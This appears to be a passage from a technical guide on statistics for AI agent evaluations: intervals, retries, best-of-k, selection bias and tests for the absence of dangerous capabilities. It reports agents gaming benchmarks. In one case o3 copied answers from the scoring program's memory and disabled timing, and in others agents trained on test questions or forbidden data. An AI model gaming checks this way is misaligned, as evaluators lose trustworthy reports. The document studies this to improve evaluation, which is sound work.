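The clustered standard error is the standard tool for answers that come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced it to many evaluators of language models. Let s̄ be the average of all n answers, each scored 0 or 1. Apart from a tiny correction, the squared clustered standard error is

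(1/n²) × Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

where s_ic is answer i in group c. The formula first adds up the deviations within each group. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a whole group does well or badly together, they pile up. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

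Miller's groups are questions about the same text, but the formula also applies to answers from the same artifact. It needs many groups to work well. With three artifacts, it gives a standard error of 5.7 points in the example instead of 6.9 (the standard deviation of 12 divided by √3), and the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. The resulting interval has about 75% coverage, the same as the bootstrap. With a single artifact, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of practically zero. It is safer to reduce each artifact to one score and calculate a t-interval from those scores.

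Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how far interval coverage drops when test problems come from few groups. With 100 school mathematics problems, each made from a different template by changing names and numbers, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the ordinary 95% interval had 99% coverage. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points but the interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell to 51%. Resampling whole groups helped only when there were enough of them. On 40 software problems, intervals made this way had 91% coverage with eight code repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

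A small correlation is enough to do this damage. The design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance, is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

for groups of m answers, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example of the single artifact, the variance between artifacts is 0.12², or 0.0144, and the total variance of an answer is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so ρ is only 0.07. With m = 1,000, however, the design effect is about 70. The true standard error is the square root of 70, or more than eight, times the ordinary one, which gives the expected 12 points.

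### Borrowing the spread from other configurations

Run-to-run variance cannot be estimated from one artifact, so the estimate has to come from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions or from systems that others had already tested, and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. This returned coverage to between 93% and 98%, even for the software problems from a single repository. But coverage remained as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

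An evaluator with only one artifact, scoring 30%, could estimate the run-to-run standard deviation from earlier experiments on similar configurations. If that were 12 percentage points, the interval for the agent's average would be about 6% to 54%. This interval is very wide, and its accuracy depends on the new configuration varying as much as the old ones.

Full pooling assumes that all configurations have the same spread. For the ten agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times, the pooled standard deviation is 2.5 points with 20 degrees of freedom. With this value, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would be 23.2 ± 3.0 instead of 23.2 ± 4.5.

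A hierarchical model assumes that the agents' spreads are similar but not identical, so it estimates each agent's spread from a weighted combination of its own runs and the other agents' runs. In a simple version, the evaluator counts the other agents' results as, say, four degrees of freedom, and Claude's own three runs add two more. The combined variance is (4 × 2.5² + 2 × 1.8²) / 6, or about 5.2, so the standard deviation is 2.3 and the interval is 23.2 ± 3.2. A full Bayesian analysis also estimates the weight given to the other agents, set to four here, from the data, although ten agents are too few to estimate it very precisely.

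Bowyer and colleagues used a hierarchical model for pass-or-fail results. The model draws each group's success probability from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall success probability. A large d means the groups have similar probabilities. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size.

Models of this kind can also pull the configurations' averages toward each other, which is risky in a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose 27 configurations fail all three of their runs and one succeeds in all three. If θ is 1/28 and d is 1, the model estimates that the successful configuration has a 76% chance of success. If d is 10, the estimate is 26%. The estimate for the one result that should worry evaluators would be lower because the other tasks were harder. It is therefore better to use the other configurations to estimate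 the spread, without adjusting each configuration's average.

### These tasks or tasks like these

An interval also depends on which tasks it is supposed to cover. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite supply of similar questions, so the standard error includes variation from the choice of questions. The interval of 18.7 to 27.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 does not include variation from the choice of tasks, because all three full runs used the same seven tests and four base models. It applies only to repeating PostTrainBench unchanged.

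An interval for performance on tests like these would use the seven test averages as the sample. Claude's averages range from 5.0 on competition mathematics to 75.9 on function calling. Their unweighted mean is 28.4, with a t-interval from about 6 to 51. Running the agent more times would barely narrow this interval. It is also only a rough guide, because the seven tests were not chosen at random and one average is far from the rest.

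In the flight-delay experiment, the gain of 0.0091 that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured for the larger GLM-5.3 on flights from 2006 has a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. The same programs gained only about 0.003 on flights from 2007, far below that interval. The interval was calculated correctly, but it covers only new agent runs on 2006 data, not a new year.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) counts protective behaviors in three language models' replies to a single written scenario, with 30 replies per condition. For a behavior that never appeared in a condition's 30 replies, the Wilson interval is 0 to 11.4%. The paper states that its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

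Evaluators need the interval for a single task when a developer claims that an agent can't do that task, and the wider interval when the claim is about a whole field, such as cyberattacks.

### Crashed, missing and disqualified runs

Every interval so far assumes that all runs have a score. In an invented example, three of five agent runs produce models that score 30, 34 and 28. The fourth produces a program that crashes, and the fifth produces a model that scores 71 but was trained on test questions. The untrained model scores 10.

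| Rule | Mean | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out both problem runs | 30.7 | 23.1 to 38.3 |
| Count both at the untrained score | 22.4 | 8.1 to 36.7 |
| Count the crash at 10 and the other run at 71 | 34.6 | 6.9 to 62.3 |

Leaving runs out gives the narrowest interval here, even though it uses the fewest runs. That interval covers only how well the agent does when nothing goes wrong, and someone who pays for five runs and gets three usable models would want the crash to count. The score of 71 may reflect memorised answers or real ability, so evaluators should test that model on new questions before they dismiss the score.

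Each exclusion rule can be defended, so evaluators who choose one after seeing the scores can choose the result too. They should write the rule down before the first run, use it for the main result, and also report the results under the alternatives. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recalculated their main figures under four exclusion rules. The gap between the best and worst agents' averages barely changed (0.0095 to 0.0098), but the best single score ranged from 0.7695 to 0.8293. They also reported separately how often an attempt produced a usable program that kept to the rules, counting crashes as failures. The larger model did so in 144 of 156 runs (Wilson interval 87.0% to 95.5%) and the smaller in 150 of 156 (91.9% to 98.2%). An average over usable programs alone would have left out these failures.

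Missing runs are harder to handle because their outcomes are unknown. A run that hit a time limit may have been attempting something ambitious, and one that a provider's safety filter stopped may have been close to the dangerous result. For pass-or-fail outcomes, evaluators can count all missing runs first as failures and then as successes. If two of eight finished runs succeeded and two more are missing, the Wilson interval is 6% to 51% under the first assumption and 17% to 69% under the second, so a range of 6% to 69% covers both.

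### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers on coding agents too rarely give even the number of runs. A complete result fits in a few lines, as in this invented example:

> The mean score was 24.5 (95% t-interval 15.0 to 34.0), with a run-to-run standard deviation of 9.0. The agent ran six times in one configuration, and each run had one final training and one scoring on the same 1,000 questions. The scores were 10, 19, 24, 28, 31 and 35. The 10 is the untrained model's score, assigned as planned to a run that crashed. Without that run, the mean was 27.4 (95% t-interval 19.7 to 35.1).

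Evaluators should disclose the following with it:

- **Runs at each level:** the number of agent runs, trainings per recipe, scorings per artifact and test questions, and which of these sources of variation the interval includes. A bare "±" should say whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
- **Every run's score:** with few runs, the list takes less space than a description of it, and readers can see separate groups or recalculate the interval.
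- **Exclusions:** the rule, when the evaluators set it, how many runs it affected, and the result without it.
- **Selection rule:** how the agent or the evaluators chose the final artifact, and on which data. Agarwal and colleagues found that a game-playing algorithm called CURL had looked better than its rival DER largely because of a scoring protocol that used maximum scores. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher.
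- **Dates and versions:** the model, scaffold, hardware and test, and when the runs took place. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agents' versions but had no record of which build of each model the provider was serving, so the dates are the only clue to a change.

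## Should an agent be judged by its average run or its best one?

A mean score describes what one attempt produces on average. Someone who can repeat the attempt and keep the best model will usually end up with a better one. Evaluators can summarise the earlier example of four runs that score 20, 20, 28 and 32 in three ways:

| Quantity | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean artifact score | What does one attempt yield on average? | 25 |
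| Best-of-k | What does someone get who makes k attempts and keeps the best artifact? | 32 for k = 4 |
| Success probability | How often does one attempt reach a set threshold? | 1 in 4 for a threshold of 30 |

### Who benefits from the best run

Someone who wants a model that can break into computer networks needs only one that works. Failed attempts take time and money, but they don't undo a success. Ten attempts at a PostTrainBench configuration with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $540. Many people can also try separately, and if one succeeds and publishes the model, the others have it too. The average attempt is a poor guide to this danger because the danger depends on the best few results the agent can produce.

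An agent's best runs also matter if a developer uses agents to train its own next models. The developer can make many attempts, keep the best and start the next round from there, so lucky gains accumulate. The best candidate is often not the last one. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve a model through its training data, agents continued past their highest score in 23 settings. The final candidate scored below that peak in 18 of them and matched it in the other five. This is a good reason to save every candidate, but it isn't evidence that agents get worse over time, because any later candidate with a higher score would have been the peak.

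The mean is still the right measure when nobody can afford to retry, as when a company can pay for only one very large training run. It is also right when every result gets used, for example if an agent trains a separate small model for each of a company's customers.

Retrying also helps only as far as someone can recognise the best artifact. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with Codex-S, an early OpenAI model that writes short programs. With one attempt per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. With 100 attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of them, so a perfect selector would gain about 40 points from the retries. Selecting the program to which the model had assigned the highest probability solved only 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points.

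Misusers will also differ in whether they can tell which of their models is best. Someone who trains a model to hack can test it on their own computer, but someone who trains one to advise on biological weapons may have no safe or cheap way to find out which of ten models gives correct advice.

### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

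1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success probability of one attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% |

An agent that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will usually fail every run of a small test, but it will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Retries don't help if the probability of success is practically zero. GPT-5 never succeeded on 195 of the tasks that Cai and colleagues set it, even with up to 256 attempts.

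Evaluators don't know p, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose p is 50% and an evaluator makes one run. The true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 75%. Using the observed rate, the formula gives 0% if the run failed and 100% if it succeeded, so the average estimate is 50%.

Chen and colleagues use an estimator that avoids this bias. For n runs with c successes, it is

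pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. About four of the 12 function-calling runs by GPT-5.1 Codex Max in PostTrainBench did very well. There are 220 ways to choose three runs from 12, and 56 of them contain none of the four, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/220, or 75%. The simple formula would give 70%.

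The pass@k estimator needs at least k runs, so it can't estimate pass@100 from 12 runs. If none of the n runs succeeded, it returns zero for every k up to n, and the evaluator instead needs an upper bound on p, the probability that a single run succeeds.

The retry formula also doesn't work with a success rate averaged over different tasks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of 500 software problems per attempt. If every problem had that success probability, five attempts would solve 88% of them at least once. The measured figure was 52.9%, because the agent nearly always solved some problems and never solved others.

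Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. They estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. They describe pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. The stronger Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 63.5% of the problems per attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A customer who relies on an agent every day should care about pass^k, while pass@k matters for misuse.

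The best settings can also depend on k. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. The higher temperature made the programs more varied, which lowered the average score but raised the chance that at least one program was right. Evaluators who tune an agent for its average score may therefore underestimate what it can do with retries.

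### The best of k scores

For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected maximum of k independent runs is

mean + d_k × SD

where SD is the run-to-run standard deviation and d_k depends only on the number of runs:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_k | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The first few retries help most. Going from one attempt to ten raises the best score by about one and a half standard deviations on average, and the next 90 attempts together add only one more. A best score therefore means little unless the evaluators state how many runs they made. One agent's best of ten runs will, on average, score 0.69 standard deviations higher than an equally good agent's best of three.

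Because d_k multiplies the standard deviation, two agents with the same mean can have very different best runs. In this invented example, models become dangerous at a score of 40:

| Agent | Mean | SD | Expected best of 3 | Expected best of 10 | Chance that 10 runs reach 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 3 | 27.5 | 29.6 | almost 0% |
| B | 25 | 12 | 35.2 | 43.5 | 67% |
| C | 30 | 3 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 0.4% |

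A ranking by mean would put C first and tie A and B, even though only B is likely to produce a dangerous model. For this purpose, the run-to-run standard deviation is part of what the agent can do, not just noise to average away.

In a milder, real case from the airline-delay experiment, the OpenCode and Hermes scaffolds had median scores of 0.7418 and 0.7437 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a gap of 0.0019. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that if each scaffold kept the best of ten attempts, the medians would be 0.7533 and 0.7607, a gap almost four times as wide. The best-of-ten figures depend heavily on the few highest of about 50 runs, so the wider gap is uncertain.

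The formula fails for scores that fall into separate groups. If a third of runs score around 90 and the rest score close to zero, three attempts produce at least one high score 70% of the time, and ten attempts do so 98% of the time. For such a configuration, the probability of success is more useful than the standard deviation.

Evaluators can estimate best-of-k from more than k runs, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve, by taking the highest score in every possible set of k runs and averaging the results. In the example with scores of 20, 20, 28 and 32, the highest scores in the six possible pairs are 20, 28, 28, 32, 32 and 32, so the best-of-2 estimate is 28.7.

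All of this assumes that someone picks the truly best artifact. If the score used for choosing has a correlation of r with the performance that matters, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain over one attempt shrinks to

d_k × r × SD

A perfect selector has an r of 1. If r is 0, the selector does no better than a random pick, so the expected result is the mean, however many attempts there are.

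### Many short attempts or one long one

With a fixed number of hours, more attempts mean shorter ones. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, made this trade-off part of its scoring. It compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks and, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe it, combines repeated attempts as best-of-k under different time budgets. Under such a rule, an agent with 40 hours could be scored on one 40-hour attempt or on the best of five eight-hour attempts.

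Neither the average run nor the best one is always the better measure. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with agents that write control programs for simulated robots. On the hardest set of tasks, each agent had either one two-hour session or three fresh 40-minute sessions, from which the evaluators kept the program with the best validation score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, respectively. They scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with the three short sessions, which could be noise. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash typically needed about an hour for their first success, and Kimi K3 needed almost an hour and a half. These three scored between 5 and 24 points lower with the short sessions. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, compared with 68% of its long ones.

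When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit in PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Opus would probably achieve a better top score with two five-hour attempts than with one ten-hour attempt, but it isn't clear whether GPT-5.1 Codex Max would. Evaluators who want to find an agent's best result have to vary the length of the attempts as well as their number, because an agent may repeatedly fail in short attempts at something it could do in one long one.

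### What retries gained on the flight task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used their 312 runs to measure how much retries help. For each agent, they drew k attempts from its 52 runs and rejected any that broke the data rules. They kept the program that scored best on the evaluation flights, which the agents could use, and looked up its score on the million hidden flights. They calculated the result over all possible draws, so it has no simulation error.

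| Attempts | Median score | Gain over one attempt | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | | |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 | 0.0063 to 0.0098 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 | 0.0085 to 0.0131 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 | 0.0113 to 0.0154 |

At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost $8. Retries mostly protected against a bad result. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the kept scores by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

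Retries can also make up for a weaker model. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash gave a median of 0.7473, almost the same as the 0.7482 from one attempt with the larger GLM-5.3, which costs about 15 times as much per run. A developer who tests a strong agent once may therefore report roughly the score that a user of a weaker agent can already get with a few attempts.

Much of this gain was specific to 2006, the year that supplied both the evaluation flights and the hidden ones. On flights from 2007, the gain from three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022 (95% interval 0.0010 to 0.0032). Only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than that code.

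The formula with r accounts for most of the drop. The rank correlation between the 2006 and 2007 scores is 0.38, and the 2007 standard deviation is 0.0060, so three attempts should gain about 0.85 × 0.38 × 0.0060, or 0.0019. For the same reason, a misuser who selects models on a test that only resembles the real task would lose part of the benefit of retrying.

### Selection bias

The highest of several scores is usually high partly because of luck in the scoring. If evaluators choose a model by its test score and then report that same score, it will be too high on average.

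Suppose the standard deviations in the nested model from earlier are again 5 points for the agent, 3 for training and 1 for scoring, which gives 5.9 in total. If all three effects follow bell curves, the best of ten scores will be about 9.1 points above the mean on average, and each effect will contribute to this lead in proportion to its variance. About 6.5 points come from a better recipe, 2.3 from lucky training and 0.3 from lucky scoring. Only the 0.3 is an error in the model's score. The gain from lucky training is real because the model keeps its trained weights.

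The error is much larger when the test is short and the models are similar. Suppose ten models would each answer 25% of questions like those in AIME correctly. Each model's score on a 30-question test then has a standard error of 7.9 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the highest of the ten scores will be about 37% on average, and all of the apparent improvement will be luck.

Some of the published comparisons with official models may have this problem. Rank and colleagues highlight an agent that trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, against 31% for Google's own version. On GPQA's 448 questions, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The main results include 42 runs of this configuration, and the agents could check their models on the same questions before submitting. A two-point lead picked from that many runs is weak evidence that an agent beat Google's developers.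 The lead on function calling, 89% against 67%, is too large to explain this way.

The remedy is to select the best candidate on one set of questions and report its score on another. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, keeps the version of the agent's code with the best validation result and runs it once on a hidden test set. In its mathematics experiment, *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) selects the best trial on AIME 2024 and reports results on other tests, including AIME 2025. During selection, the model answers each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 32 times. This averages out the randomness in its answers, but the selection still favors a model that happens to suit those 30 problems, so separate tests are still needed.

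With large test sets, the choice of which run to keep can be nearly perfect. On the flight task, choosing by the hidden scores would have raised the average score of the kept runs by at most 0.00005.

### Rule-breaking at the top of the ranking

In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five added the labelled evaluation flights to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights they had to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. These five scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

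Few runs broke the rules, but selecting for the highest score makes it more likely that one of them is chosen. When attempts are drawn at random from all 312 runs and the one with the highest hidden score is kept, that run is one of the seven rule-breaking runs in about 2% of cases with one attempt, 20% with ten and 90% with 100. The median hardly reflects this, since omitting the compliance check raises the median best-of-ten score only from 0.7548 to 0.7565. Evaluators have to check for violations before they rank the runs, because an audit of typical runs would probably miss them.

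The same difficulty had appeared on RE-Bench more than a year earlier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in the post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 eventually cheated in every trajectory on one RE-Bench task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of METR's tasks, perhaps because RE-Bench lets the agent see the entire scoring function. In one example, o3 had to write a fast GPU program. Its code instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which that program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step needed to time it properly.

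METR looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs by hand. Where it found cheating, it read every run of the task and found many more attempts, most of which had failed to raise the score. Checking only the highest scores is therefore not enough to learn how often an agent tries to cheat. METR excludes successful cheating from its reported results but warns that it may miss some. Checking is still necessary when an agent is told not to cheat, since o3 planned to cheat in most runs of one task despite that instruction.

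### An attacker doesn't follow the rules

There is a good objection to throwing out such runs. A benchmark's rules exist to make scores comparable, and if an agent produces a strong model by breaking one, the model is still strong. Whether the result counts as evidence of a capability depends on what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Trained on extra labelled data (flight task) | Yes, if the attacker has such data |
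| Used a stronger model to write training data without permission (GPT-5.1 Codex Max) | Yes, if the attacker has access to that model |
| Studied its failures on the test and wrote training data to correct them (Claude Opus 4.6) | Probably, since an attacker can do the same with a test of their own |
| Calculated features from the batch it had to predict (flight task) | Only if the attacker's cases come in similar batches |
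| Trained on the test questions themselves (several agents) | Only as far as the model also improves on new questions |
| Submitted a finished model that others had trained (Kimi K2.5) | The attacker could download it without the agent |
| Changed the scoring code or copied its answers (o3) | No, because the artifact is no better at the task |

The clearest real improvement came from the runs that trained on the evaluation flights. Those flights were from 2006, like the hidden ones, while the permitted training data was from 2005. The resulting models also stayed well ahead on the 2007 flights, which no agent had seen, so they had apparently learned something useful from the more recent data.

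MiniMax M2.5 came closer to the other extreme in PostTrainBench, where it loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data and repeated them ten times. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. A high score after that would come mostly from memorization. Tampering with the scoring code doesn't improve the trained model at all, although it may be worrying for other reasons.

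When a run breaks the rules but may still have produced a capable model, evaluators can usually find out by testing the model on new questions. PostTrainBench resets flagged runs to the base model's score, which is reasonable in a competition between agents, but in an inability argument it could record a dangerous model as a failure. To support such an argument, evaluators should keep two sets of results, one for runs that followed the rules and one for every trained model, scored on questions that no agent could have seen.

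Even the second set will understate what an attacker could get if the agents were told to follow the rules and mostly did. Only five of the 312 flight-delay runs (1.6%) trained on the evaluation data, and all five scored at least 0.7855. If the instructions had allowed it, most runs would presumably have used that data, and a score that looked rare might have been typical.

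## What do several failed runs show about a dangerous capability?

Suppose an agent produces a dangerous model in 20% of its runs. If evaluators run it three times, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three runs fail. But someone who runs the same agent 20 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one dangerous model. Evaluators could therefore easily see three failures from an agent that a persistent misuser could rely on.

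### The upper bound after n failures

An agent with success probability p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher p would make the record even less likely, so evaluators can rule out higher values with 95% confidence. The table also shows what the bound would mean for a misuser with 20 attempts, and what the failed runs would cost at $54 each, the price of one PostTrainBench configuration with Claude Opus 4.6.

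| Failed runs | Upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that bound | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | almost 100% | $160 |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | $540 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% | $1,600 |
| 59 | 5% | 64% | $3,200 |
| 299 | 1% | 18% | $16,000 |

As with a confidence interval, the 95% describes how reliable the method is. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is below the bound, which also depends on how dangerous the agent seemed before the runs.

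For larger samples, the rule of three puts the bound at roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule only for samples above 30. For ten runs it gives 30% instead of 26%, and for three runs it gives 100%.

Evaluators can choose another confidence level by replacing 0.05 with one minus that level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes this flexibility as useful for small medical studies. But published bounds are easy to misread because their confidence levels can differ. *REIN* (2026), a paper on language models that abstain from questions beyond their ability, reports that after 16 wrong answers the chance of a correct one is at most 13.4%. That is a 90% bound, and the 95% bound would be 17.1%. A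 two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, which raises the bound after three failures from 63% to 71%.

### What the bound means for someone with many attempts

If a misuser makes k attempts, the corresponding bound on the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of at least one success in another n attempts is also 95%, however large n is. Evaluators who see only failures therefore can't rule out that a misuser who makes the same number of attempts will probably succeed. To show with 95% confidence that 20 attempts have at most a 10% chance of producing a success, evaluators would need 569 failures and no successes, or about 28 for every attempt the misuser makes. To show that the chance is at most 1%, they would need 5,962.

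The number of attempts for which failed runs can support a risk limit also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024) in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models had to complete a task with four milestones. Phuong and colleagues started each model ten times at the beginning of every milestone, and all 40 runs failed. If a failure always sends the agent back to the start, these results support, at 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on the chance of completing the task over 166 complete trials. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support the same limit for only ten attempts, each at a single milestone.

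The difference is so large because an agent that loses its progress has to pass all four milestones in a row. If all milestones are equally hard, the highest success probability for each milestone that fits the 40 failures is about 8.8%, and 8.8% to the fourth power is 0.006%. An agent that keeps its progress has to pass each milestone once, at any time. Someone who uses an agent to train a model can save the dataset, the code and every checkpoint, so the limit of ten attempts seems closer to their situation. Both calculations also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher in real use than in the test.

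### Testing a negative claim

No number of failed runs can prove that an agent can't do a task, because a small enough success probability is always consistent with the results. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi have evaluators try to show instead that the agent's true success rate is below a chosen threshold, p₀, which is a claim they can test.

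The test starts from the assumption that the success rate is at least p₀. After n runs with s successes, the evaluators use the binomial formula to calculate the probability of s or fewer successes if the rate were exactly p₀. If this probability is 5% or less, they conclude that the rate is below p₀. If p₀ is 20%, ten failures in ten runs have a probability of 10.7%, which is too high to support that conclusion, but 14 failures in 14 runs have a probability of 4.4%, which is low enough.

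The claim can survive a success if the evaluators planned for one. Allowing for it takes more runs, but makes it less likely that an acceptable agent fails the test through bad luck. With a threshold of 5%, an agent whose true success rate is 1% has these chances:

| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

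Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found several widely cited negative results underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Most evaluations use few runs, and three runs can't support a claim with a threshold below 63%, even if the agent has no chance of success.

Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, because it depends on how much harm one success would do and how many attempts people are likely to make. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the agent passes.

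When evaluators test several capabilities, they have more chances to clear one by mistake. If ten capabilities all sit exactly at their thresholds and each test has a 5% error rate, the evaluators will wrongly clear at least one of them 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 5%, each capability would need 104 failures instead of 59. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the ten probabilities from the tests and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. In its basic form, though, it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, not that all ten are.

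No correction is necessary if the developer claims safety only when all ten capabilities pass. That claim is wrong only if at least one capability is at or above its threshold, and any such capability has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The correction matters when a developer publishes a separate claim for each capability that passed.

### Sequential testing

Evaluators who pay for every run would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The usual method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose they consider a 2% success rate acceptable and a 20% rate dangerous, and they accept a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous agent and a 10% chance of failing an acceptable one.

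A run fails 98% of the time at the acceptable rate and 80% of the time at the dangerous rate, so each failure favors the acceptable rate by a factor of 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. A success is ten times as likely at the dangerous rate, so its factor is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. The evaluators start at 1 and multiply by 1.225 after each failure and by 0.1 after each success. They clear the agent if the product reaches 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, reject the claim of safety if it falls to 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105, and otherwise continue.

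| Runs so far | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 0.10 | reject the claim |
| 10 failures | 7.6 | continue |
| 15 failures | 21 | clear the agent |
| 5 failures, then 1 success | 0.28 | continue |
| 5 failures, 1 success, then 21 failures | 20 | clear the agent |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 22 runs and allow one success. If the agent always fails, the sequential test ends after 15 runs, 32% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

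However, a failure provides no more evidence in the sequential test than in the fixed test. An agent with a 20% success rate fails 13 times in a row 5.5% of the time, so no test with a 5% error rate can clear an agent after 13 failures. The fixed test takes longer only because it includes extra runs to allow for one success. For an agent that always fails, the sequential test takes no fewer runs than a fixed test of 14 runs that allows no successes.

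In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports a much larger saving of 78% in an experiment with 7,605 runs, using Wald's test to check whether an update has made an agent worse at ordinary jobs such as customer support. Successes are common there and a large drop shows up quickly, so the figure probably doesn't carry over to rare dangerous successes. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluations cheaper, also finds that the savings from sequential methods depend on difficulty. An agent with a success rate between 2% and 20% can take many more runs to classify. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when runs are too few to decide, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities should have it too. Otherwise a developer whose budget runs out may be tempted to count the lack of a verdict as a pass.

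Unplanned checks raise the error rate here, as they do when evaluators compare two agents. Suppose a developer plans 14 runs to rule out a success rate of 20%, and one of them succeeds. The developer then extends the test to 22 runs, allowing one success, and if necessary to 30, allowing two. Each of the three tests has an error rate below 5% when used alone, but together they clear an agent with a 20% success rate 8.6% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only when the number of observations is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary ones but all valid together, so evaluators can check the results after every run and stop whenever they like.

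Sequential tests also make results harder to reproduce. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on the results, so it can change when someone repeats the evaluation. Evaluators should therefore publish the stopping rule and the order of the outcomes along with the number of runs.

### How much should failures change a belief?

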